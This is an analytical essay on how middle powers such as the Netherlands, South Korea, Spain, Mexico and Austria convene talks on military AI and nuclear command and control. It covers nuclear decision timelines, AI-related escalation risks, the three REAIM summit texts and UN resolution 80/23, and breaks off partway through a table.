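# Middle powers as conveners of talks on military AI and nuclear risk

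## Military AI, nuclear command and the states called middle powers

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find targets, steer drones and maintain equipment. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, according to a study of escalation by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025). No treaty deals with the overlap between military AI and nuclear weapons. The major military powers (the United States, China and Russia) have the most to decide about it but have shown little interest in negotiating. Other states, including the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Mexico and Austria, have tried to start talks instead. Diplomats call them middle powers, which roughly means states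 that have significant diplomatic, economic or technical influence but cannot set the terms of world security alone.

Much of this diplomacy concerns "human control", the requirement that people, not machines, make specified decisions. Almost everyone accepts the phrase, but what it commits a state to depends on which part of nuclear command the speaker means.

### What nuclear command and control does

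Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to warn of attack and to decide on, order or prevent nuclear use. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, flying command posts, radio links, and receivers in submarines and bombers. Successive governments added these piecemeal from the 1950s on. The system must meet what the Pentagon calls the "always/never" requirement, under which a weapon must always be usable when the president orders it and must never go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict because a faster path for genuine orders also lets mistakes through faster.

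Warning is the first of these functions to operate. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars then track the missile. The American system raises an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor agree, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). Machine learning could pick launch signatures out of background noise, merge satellite and radar data faster, and help tell warheads from decoys.

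After a detection, officers assess whether it is real, where the missiles are heading and how large the attack is. Software already does much of this arithmetic and displays response options. Newer AI could write the summary a commander reads and recommend a course of action. Staffs do most of their planning in peacetime. Older planning software worked from fixed flight profiles and prepared plans, but Saltini and colleagues expect AI to keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence changes.

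Very few people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, the leader alone decides in the United States, Russia and France, while China may require a collective body to authorise use. India has a Political Council under the prime minister, supported by an Executive Council. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that human judgement would remain the final authority. AI would therefore mainly affect what information reaches the leader and how quickly.

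After the decision, a command centre sends it as a short coded message, and crews check that the message is authentic before they act. Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, adds a last task, keeping control of whatever forces survive. AI could route messages around jammed or broken links. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also includes a more extreme possible use, automated retaliatory launch, which is what most people picture when they hear "AI and nuclear weapons".

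It is hard to establish how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired US general John Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command system. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration into nuclear systems as under way. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), the SIPRI yearbook for 2026 says AI is currently used for support work such as maintenance and monitoring. These statements are compatible if "nuclear systems" includes such support work. But the details are secret, so outside analysts have to infer them. Saltini and colleagues rely on official posture statements and contractors' descriptions, while Saalman's *AI in Chinese,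 Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026) draws on technical journals, media and industry reports as well as official papers.

### How many minutes a leader has

The best-known public timeline of a U.S. nuclear launch decision comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of quick-launch postures. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) assumed that Russia attacks the United States with land-based missiles and that the president wants to fire back before the warheads arrive.

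| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' hot plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
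| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

That gives the president about seven minutes. If radar confirmation comes only at minute 15, a president who waits for it has two minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis uses a different method and reaches a similar estimate of "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh options.

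The deadline comes from the policy of "launch under attack", which an article in War on the Rocks dates to 1979. It gives the president the option of firing the silo missiles before an incoming strike destroys them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin firing only at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who let the seven minutes pass would risk the silos but still have the submarines at sea. These times don't apply to every nuclear-armed state. France has no launch-on-warning posture, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, SIPRI notes, which would slow a launch. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so missiles between them would arrive much sooner.

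### How AI could raise nuclear risk, and how it could lower it

False warnings of missile attack are a long-standing fear. The 2011 American instruction on missile warning, which Peter Hayes obtained through a freedom of information request, states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated" (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Operators can only adjust how often such reports occur. They need warnings of an attack on North America to be almost free of error, but for shorter-range missiles in a regional theatre they put speed first and accept more false reports. A machine-learning system has the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. It also has no real attack to train on, because every alarm of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false, so developers must use simulated attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible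 Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) warns that a model may behave unpredictably when the real event differs from its training data.

An adversary could also manipulate warning information. Shanahan describes fabricated audio or video of leaders in a crisis, and tailored disinformation that distorts the indicators analysts watch. Poisoned training data would do similar damage and be harder to notice.

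Shortened decision time is a separate danger that can arise even without AI in the nuclear system. If AI speeds up a conventional war, leaders must judge an adversary's intentions faster, and SIPRI expects more misreading as a result. The Future of Life Institute also makes the opposite case, that software that finishes an analysis sooner leaves a person more time to think. Whether leaders get that time depends on how the military uses it. If both sides use the time saved to react faster, neither gains an advantage, and each may hand more decisions to machines.

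Over-reliance on machine advice, which psychologists call automation bias, would be hardest to notice. People tend to accept a system's output without checking it, and SIPRI points out that they may do so even when they understand its logic, because the data are complex or time is short. Shanahan adds that a leader may not know AI contributed to an assessment. It could have been used several steps earlier, in an intelligence summary that nobody thought of as nuclear. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry that too much information could overwhelm decision-makers in a crisis. All this makes it less reassuring that a human decides. The usual counter-example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to report what turned out to be a false alarm. But he had reasons to doubt the machine and enough time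 to act on them, and an officer in a future crisis may have neither.

Conventional AI systems that threaten nuclear forces raise the risk of nuclear use even though they are outside the nuclear command system. Deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. If AI-assisted surveillance and precision weapons can find mobile launchers or submarines, their owner may feel pressure to fire early in a crisis. Equipment shared between nuclear and conventional forces adds to the danger. The same American satellites warn of both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire either kind of warhead. SIPRI records that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that might prompt nuclear use. SIPRI assesses that large and varied arsenals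 will probably stay survivable in the near term, while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed. The risk from conventional systems is also why states disagree about whether to discuss nuclear command alone or military AI as a whole.

The claimed benefits involve the same functions. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early warning is already partly automated and that AI could improve how the system processes and verifies information. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that better reconnaissance could give mistrustful rivals more credible information about each other and that AI could help verify disarmament. Shanahan accepts several such benefits, including safer warheads and better monitoring of arms control agreements, but judges that the dangers of much faster timelines, or of less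 human involvement in launch decisions, probably outweigh them. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, also discuss both opportunities and risks.

The disagreement is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Better detection is good if it really is more accurate and if the person deciding gets the time it saves. Outsiders cannot test the first condition because the error rates are secret, but governments could address it in talks with each other.

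### Which states count as middle powers

There is no agreed definition of a middle power. One approach defines middle powers by resources such as population, economic output and military spending. Another defines them by behaviour, as states that habitually work through coalitions, mediation and international institutions. A newer approach looks at AI capability. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025), a policy note for a commission that the Dutch government set up, names Turkey, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Soliman argues that these states can act as a bridge between the great powers and the Global South because they combine advanced technology with independent foreign policies.

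The table applies the three approaches to five states. REAIM is the summit series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands began with South Korea in 2023.

| State | Resources | Behaviour | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Among the fifteen largest economies | Hosted the 2024 REAIM summit | Government spends over $3 billion a year on AI |
| Netherlands | Among the twenty largest economies, with 18 million people | Began REAIM | Home of ASML, on whose machines makers of the most advanced chips depend |
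| Mexico | Among the fifteen largest economies | Led the 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America | Not on Soliman's list |
| India | The most populous state, among the six largest economies | Led summits of the Global Partnership on AI; has not endorsed the REAIM declarations | Over 140 AI-based surveillance systems on its borders |
| United Kingdom | Among the six largest economies, with a permanent Security Council seat | Hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 | Home of Google DeepMind |

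South Korea counts as a middle power whether the term is defined by resources, behaviour or AI capability. Each of the other states fits poorly under at least one of these definitions. By resources alone, India and the United Kingdom look too big and the Netherlands a little small, and there is no principled place to draw the line. A definition based on behaviour fits the Netherlands and Mexico well, but it is nearly circular. If a middle power is defined as a state that convenes talks, the finding that middle powers convene talks is true by definition. AI capability is the most relevant criterion for this subject but produces the oddest list, since it leaves out Mexico and Austria, which have pressed the nuclear question harder than most states.

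All five states fit the loose definition of a middle power as a state with real influence but not enough to set the terms alone. That definition is good enough for most purposes, but it hides a difference that matters in a negotiation. India and the United Kingdom would be bargaining over their own nuclear arsenals, while South Korea and the Netherlands would be discussing another state's weapons that protect them. Mexico has no such stake. A state's relation to nuclear weapons may predict how it negotiates better than its size does.

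### Living under another state's weapons

Extended deterrence, also called a nuclear umbrella, is a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The promise must persuade adversaries not to attack and persuade the ally that it doesn't need nuclear weapons of its own. Among the middle powers active on military AI, the Netherlands, Spain and Canada have this protection through NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have it through their own alliances with the United States. Austria and Mexico have no such protection. Russia makes a similar promise to Belarus.

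Some protected states also take part in nuclear command and warning. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (2019) counted nine states with nuclear weapons but fourteen with nuclear command systems. Canada and the United States jointly run NORAD, the North American warning command, whose commander must warn both governments of an attack. Radars in England and Greenland feed the same network. Cotton has described AI as a way to share information with allies quickly, so some of these governments could receive warnings processed by AI.

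They have much less say over the decision. According to the U.S. Department of Defense handbook on nuclear matters, the president "may consult with U.S. allies", depending on the crisis. Blair's timeline includes no time for this consultation. An ally therefore has a strong interest in how the warning system works but very little control over it. This gives allies a motive to convene talks, but also a reason to be careful about what they ask of their protector there.

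### What convening involves

A state that convenes talks has to settle several matters that seem procedural but are substantive, starting with the question to be discussed. If the host asks whether a human should decide on nuclear use, agreement is fairly easy, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed this principle in November 2024. If the host asks which AI tools may inform that human, the talks get closer to what militaries actually do and to what they keep secret.

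The choice of participants is tied to the decision rule, because consensus gives every state in the room a veto. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) use consensus in their Geneva discussions of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Majority voting removes the veto, but the outvoted states may ignore the result. A host can also skip voting and invite states to sign a text.

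Someone must supply a text, and the wording of first drafts tends to last. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the sentence on human control in the 2024 REAIM declaration repeats one that France, the United Kingdom and the United States had written two years earlier. Finally, a declaration needs follow-up, such as another meeting, a reporting duty or an office that answers letters, or it remains only an announcement.

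These choices combine into four common forms. A summit declaration is a political statement that willing governments endorse. It is quick but not legally binding. A UN General Assembly resolution on weapons goes to a vote first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, and then in the full Assembly, where each member has one vote. It is a recommendation, but there is a public record of who voted for and against it. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 dealt with military AI in general, and resolution 80/23 dealt with the nuclear side. A treaty conference negotiates a text that binds only the states that ratify it. The conference's rules of procedure determine whether a single objector can block agreement.

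Unofficial dialogue brings together experts, sometimes with officials who attend in a private capacity. People can say more there because nobody can commit a government. From 2022 to 2024, a Geneva policy centre and an Indian think tank ran a series of such dialogues for experts from the P5, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The series held four in-person roundtables while official channels among the five were breaking down. SIPRI has since gathered diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states in Stockholm to work through three escalation scenarios. Both efforts included people whom a summit declaration has so far failed to attract.

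There are three competing views on who should lead. The first is that willing middle powers should agree on responsible practice among themselves, without the United States and China, and let others join later. The second is that the United Nations majority should set the rule, because a nuclear war would harm every state and most have no say in starting one. The third is that the nuclear-armed states must agree first, because only they run the systems in question and can change them.

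## The view that middle powers should go ahead without the United States and China

Armies are already using AI in Ukraine and Gaza, while diplomats in Geneva have debated autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University think middle powers should address that gap now. Their paper *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published in February 2026, a week after the third REAIM summit, describes two dangers. The first is that governments are fielding AI under haphazard policies, or none, and have no way to learn good practice from one another. The second, in the longer run, is that negotiators may write rules for technology that no longer works the way they imagine.

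Horowitz and Kahn base their remedy on the claim that armed forces want help using AI "safely and effectively". Guidance on testing a system or training its operators is useful to the army that adopts it, even if the American and Chinese armed forces ignore it. The absence of the largest powers therefore matters less than it would in a treaty limiting weapons. Middle powers also have a forum in REAIM, since they created it and have hosted every summit. Horowitz and Kahn would keep inviting the United States and China but would not worry about how far they take part. They concede that this makes a broad international consensus less likely, but they think it would be a mistake to scale the summits back until Washington's foreign policy settles.

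REAIM's procedure suits a plan to go ahead without the United States and China, because a government that dislikes a summit text can decline to endorse it but cannot stop others from endorsing it.

Two other writers also want middle powers to lead, but they expect different things of the major powers. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, expects little from them for now. He wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the military powers see its value. Ariga (2026), in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, thinks American allies can bargain with the United States for safeguards now, using the supply chains on which American AI depends. Horowitz and Kahn's plan could do some good even if the major powers never support a code and the allies get no bargain.

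### Three summits

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It was part conference and part trade fair. *REAIM 2023* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) lists four high-level sessions, about 35 smaller ones, 20 AI demonstrations, and separate programmes for academics and students.

The summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 numbered paragraphs, and in most of them the endorsers recognise, stress or invite something. Their firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use AI. They also acknowledge that an army that adopts AI late may fall behind, and that one that adopts it without enough testing may do harm by accident. They invite states to write national strategies and share good practice. In his closing speech at the summit,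 the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), said that more than 60 countries had endorsed the text. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including the United States and China.

South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. Beforehand, the Dutch and South Korean governments ran five regional consultations with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Turkey, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research wrote up in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024). The summit drew 1,952 people from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), South Korea's foreign minister counted three plenary sessions, 47 break-out sessions and a ministers' round table.

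REAIM (2024) called the second text the Blueprint for Action. Its endorsers acknowledge that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people must keep an appropriate role, including judgement and control over the use of force. They agree that operators should be able to understand and trace what a system produces. They also commit to further talks and to closing the knowledge gap between countries, and stress that none of this should hamper research and innovation. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) counted 61 endorsing states, including the United States. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that about 30 other governments present, including China's, did not endorse the text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the time that "we will never have the whole world on board".

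Spain had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025 but held it in A Coruña in February 2026. It too followed regional consultations, with France and Kenya among the partners, according to UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Summit 2026* describes Spain's aim as turning agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures".

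REAIM's third text, Pathways to Action, reads like a checklist for a defence ministry. Its 21 recommendations include assessing risks before deployment, testing each system for a defined use, checking that AI-enabled weapons are lawful, keeping audit trails and naming an official responsible for AI. The text also lists voluntary confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misreading an adversary without limiting weapons. For example, endorsers might exchange information about national oversight, visit each other's facilities or set up ways to communicate in a crisis.

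Only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed this text at the summit, but others did so later. There were 39 endorsements when Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) appeared, and 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The official list (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration*, 2026) had 45 names by July.

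| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Netherlands | South Korea | Spain |
| Co-hosts | South Korea | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, United Kingdom | – |
| Attendance | About 2,000 people from 100 countries | 1,952 people from 96 countries | 85 states |
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsements | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July |
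| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | Not invited | Not invited | Not invited |

### Nuclear weapons in the three texts

Only the Seoul text mentions nuclear weapons.

| Subject | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in nuclear use | No mention | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing the decision | No mention |
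| Human role in general | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions | The same, plus appropriate human involvement | AI that supports decisions should not replace human judgement |
| Spread of weapons of mass destruction | No mention | AI must not contribute to it | No mention |
| Disarmament | No mention | AI should support it; the ultimate goal is a world without nuclear weapons | No mention |
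| Escalation | A concern | A risk, along with an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict | A risk; states might arrange crisis communication |

In Seoul, the Blueprint's endorsers stressed that people must keep control of, and stay involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This wording, which came from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers much more than the launch order. "Informing" a decision includes warning and assessment, the stages where AI is most likely to play a part, and "executing" it includes transmitting the order and the work of the crews. Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed a narrower principle of human control, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's acceptance of this principle suggests that it declined the Blueprint for reasons other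 than this principle.

The clause also gives nuclear-armed states considerable discretion. The word "sovereign" reserves the decision to them, and each government can judge which actions are "critical". States only stress the need for human control here, whereas they "commit" to other things elsewhere in the Blueprint.

The A Coruña text has no such clause, not even a weaker one. Its nearest passage covers decision-support systems in general and says the right degree of human involvement depends on the operational context, the function and the risks. Applied to nuclear command, that would be a looser standard than Seoul's. The endorsers did not withdraw the earlier clause. They describe their text as building on the Blueprint and promise to make all three texts better known to industry. A state that endorsed the Blueprint therefore still formally supports the nuclear clause, but one that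 has endorsed only the 2026 text has made no specific commitment on nuclear command through REAIM.

### The Global Commission and the American declaration

The omission is more striking because REAIM's own advisers had recommended going further. The Dutch government announced a Global Commission of experts at the first summit, as the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) records, to define military AI and set out the conditions for governing it. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, with five core recommendations:

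- root military AI in ethical principles and international law
- adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life
- agree a legally binding commitment to human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use
- set up a permanent forum for dialogue
- create a central network of experts to spread knowledge

RSIS finds the first two in the A Coruña text but none of the other three. The endorsers only "take note" of the report as a whole, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a document without accepting it. The commission's nuclear proposal was narrower than the Seoul clause because it covered only authorisation, but it would have been legally binding on states.

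The RSIS commentary attributes the omission to the reluctance of nuclear-armed states to accept conditions on their arsenals. This explains the rejection of a binding agreement well, but it explains the omission of the Seoul clause less well, because three permanent members of the Security Council had written that clause and, as the Future of Life Institute notes, had endorsed the Blueprint. The hosts may have hoped that a text without nuclear weapons would attract more signatures. If so, the omission failed to win over the United States and China. Such a motive would also mean that states can influence a text without a formal veto, because its drafters try to anticipate their objections.

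The United States once had a parallel project, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary norms that it launched at The Hague in 2023 for other governments to endorse. Hoekstra welcomed it at the time as a response to the Call to Action. According to *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026), the endorsing states held a single plenary meeting under the Biden administration and formed three working groups, on assurance (showing that a system is reliable and safe), accountability and oversight, but all this work stopped when the administration changed in early 2025.

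Horowitz and Kahn want REAIM to take over some of the declaration's work helping states that lack the expertise to write policies or test systems. Harjani would revive the working groups inside REAIM and have them draft guidelines on specific issues. This seems a sensible use of an abandoned project, and it needs no American signature. But the groups would probably lose American officials' experience with military AI. Other governments would have to supply the staff and be willing to share what their own armies have learned.

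### Why fewer states endorsed

An obvious objection to going ahead is that support is falling. Endorsements at the summit itself fell by more than two-fifths, from 61 in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña. They fell by about a quarter if states that joined later are counted. Attendance fell much less, so many governments still wanted to attend but did not want to sign.

Of the 57 endorsers on the official Dutch list of 2023, 24 are missing from Spain's official list, including the United States, China, Malaysia, Serbia and Rwanda. Seven other NATO members (Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and the three Baltic states) and seven Arab endorsers, among them Jordan, Kuwait and Qatar, are also missing. Spain's list has twelve new names, including Austria, Ireland, Ukraine, Pakistan, Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines. Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Mexico are on neither list.

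Delegates at A Coruña told reporters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of joint statements, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn agree that a government unsure of its future relations with Washington will hesitate to sign principles that Washington might oppose. This explanation would fit Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. A transatlantic quarrel also does not obviously explain why Jordan or Qatar dropped out.

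Others point to the text as a reason for the absences. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Just Security also links the absences to the more detailed measures, but notes that no government had officially explained its choice. In Seoul, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR had warned that going "too fast, too soon" might put many countries off.

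If the detail of the text drove states away, the lower number is partly a result of more useful content, and Horowitz and Kahn should be willing to accept it. But the detail cannot fully explain the lower number, because the text demands so little and is full of phrases such as "consider", "encourage" and "where consistent with national security". The summit's delay may also have mattered. The RSIS commentary attributes lost momentum to the delay and rejects the idea that the UN had drawn states away, since the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI.

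The list's makeup is a more serious problem than its length. More than half of the 45 are European. Of the five states that Soliman named as middle powers in AI, only Turkey and South Korea have endorsed the 2026 text; India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. Mexico, which has pressed for nuclear disarmament for decades, is also missing. The term "middle powers" therefore fits the group that would go ahead only loosely. But the group does include France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, three nuclear-armed states that can change their own practice.

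### Guidance that binds nobody

The three texts are not legally binding and contain no deadline or duty to report, so a government can endorse all 21 recommendations from A Coruña and carry out none of them. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the texts are unenforceable, but value them as a record of what states think is urgent and value the summits as a place where armies can learn from each other.

How much the absence of the United States and China matters depends on the recommendation. Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but each fears being the only one to hold back. That description fits limits on what weapons may do, but it fits testing, training and record-keeping less well, because an army benefits from knowing when its own systems fail, whatever its rivals do. Much of the A Coruña text deals with measures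 like these, which governments have some reason to adopt without a treaty.

But testing takes time, and some governments now consider delay the greater danger. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, which Ariga analyses, directs that new frontier models reach operational settings within 30 days of public release. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A panel at the opening session in A Coruña similarly recommended shortening military procurement. *Artificial Urgency* criticises that advice because procurement is when an army checks that a system is fit for use.

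Ariga's answer is to attach conditions to things that states want. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and computer chips, includes the Netherlands and South Korea. Ariga proposes common standards within it for testing, audits and incident reports. Firms would have to meet them to sell to members, and projects would have to meet them to use shared computing power, which would give voluntary principles commercial consequences. But the United States, as the initiative's leader, would have to agree, or at least not object. Ariga also describes how allies that buy American systems come to depend on American software updates and technical standards, which weakens their bargaining position.

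The limits are plainer for nuclear risk. An army without nuclear weapons can adopt every recommendation on testing and still have no effect on how a nuclear-armed state processes missile warnings. REAIM can help directly where its endorsers have nuclear weapons, and indirectly where AI in their conventional forces might alarm a nuclear-armed neighbour. Crisis-communication arrangements would be useful in both cases, but each endorser would need a willing partner, and many endorsers' main adversary is outside the group.

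### An invitation that not everyone accepts

A central part of Horowitz and Kahn's proposal is that the major powers can still take part, and there is some reason to think they might. The United States has endorsed two of the three texts and China one. Both sent delegations to A Coruña, though much smaller ones than to Seoul. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) observes that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. The United States may therefore find it easier to rejoin a forum run by middle powers than a UN process.

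China's position is less clear. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* includes an official summary in which the head of China's delegation in A Coruña said that weapons should always remain under human control and called for the United Nations to play its part. It also reports an analysis by Jin Liang of the newspaper Beijing Daily, who argued that "responsible use" was too vague and that the rules could lock in the lead of Western countries. Jin also thought that Beijing wanted to stay free to develop military AI while it caught up. Better consultation might ease the first two concerns, but the third would remain.

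Russia has not been invited to any of the summits, because of its invasion of Ukraine. At UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, its delegation called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on others. Russia might well have stayed away even if invited. Still, the standing invitation that Horowitz and Kahn promise covers only the United States and China, and a group that excludes one of the two largest nuclear powers cannot settle much about nuclear command.

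### The fourth summit

After A Coruña it was unclear whether there would be another summit, until Kenya offered on 19 June 2026 to host one in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. It will be the first in Africa. Kenya had already co-hosted the Seoul summit and convened African consultations in 2024 and 2025. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the Nairobi summit would concentrate on putting responsible AI into practice through training, stronger institutions and closer work with industry (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*).

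Harjani advises Kenya not to make another declaration its main aim. Besides the working groups, he suggests a permanent forum with companies, which are often absent from diplomatic talks, and broader regional consultations. He thinks REAIM can handle technical questions that would not suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military systems or how AI affects commanders' decisions. Just Security suggests that Nairobi could give countries of the Global South better access to the companies and researchers developing the technology.

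This is close to the summit Horowitz and Kahn wanted, one useful to the states that attend. Neither Thigo's stated aims nor Harjani's proposals include nuclear command. Unless Kenya or another government puts the subject back on the agenda, the clause from Seoul will remain REAIM's only agreed language on nuclear weapons.

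## The view that the United Nations majority should set the rule

In July 2025, between the second and third REAIM summits, Mexico began consulting other governments about a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. Mexico, Austria and their partners want every government, including those with no nuclear weapons and little military AI, to have a say in what the nuclear-armed states may leave to AI. Horowitz and Kahn instead want willing governments to improve what their own armies do.

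Supporters of this view argue first that fallout and ruined harvests from a nuclear war would also harm states that took no part in it. Austria leads a separate resolution on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, lists 135 states in support that year. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, two of Mexico's first co-sponsors, have already suffered some of this harm. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested them in what is now Kiribati.

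Supporters also argue that every state is entitled to speak about the risk if all would bear the consequences. The sponsors cite a document that the General Assembly adopted at a special session in 1978, under which all states, not only nuclear-armed ones, should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. Zimbabwe, which voted for the resolution, wants nuclear-armed states to account for themselves to the whole international community through reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

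The last argument for this view is that majority voting lets the General Assembly state a norm over the objections of the most powerful states. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which require consensus, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

A vote also puts governments on record. No government officially explained why it stayed off the A Coruña list, but Reaching Critical Will lists fourteen governments, seven of them nuclear-armed, that explained their votes on Mexico's text.

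### The text of resolution 80/23

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) in October 2025. The draft's catalogue entry lists ten more sponsors: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Equatorial Guinea, Honduras, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the sixteen has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO.

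The four operative paragraphs follow nine preambular ones, which contain reasons but no requests. In the first three, the Assembly calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, recalls the 1978 document, and says that reducing nuclear risk is urgent but no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth, it notes that armed forces are adopting AI widely and refers to resolution 79/239 from the year before.

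The fifth and sixth paragraphs describe how AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort what decision-makers see and shorten the time they have to respond. AI systems can also malfunction, be hacked, carry biases from their training data or "hallucinate" (produce false output that looks sound). Any of these problems could lead to accidental, unintended or unauthorised use.

The seventh and eighth paragraphs quote two promises that nuclear-armed states have already made: the Chinese and American statement of November 2024, and the broader French and British commitment, whose wording REAIM's Seoul text repeats. The ninth acknowledges that AI might help to verify disarmament and make it more transparent.

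The operative paragraphs are short.

| Paragraph | What the Assembly does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
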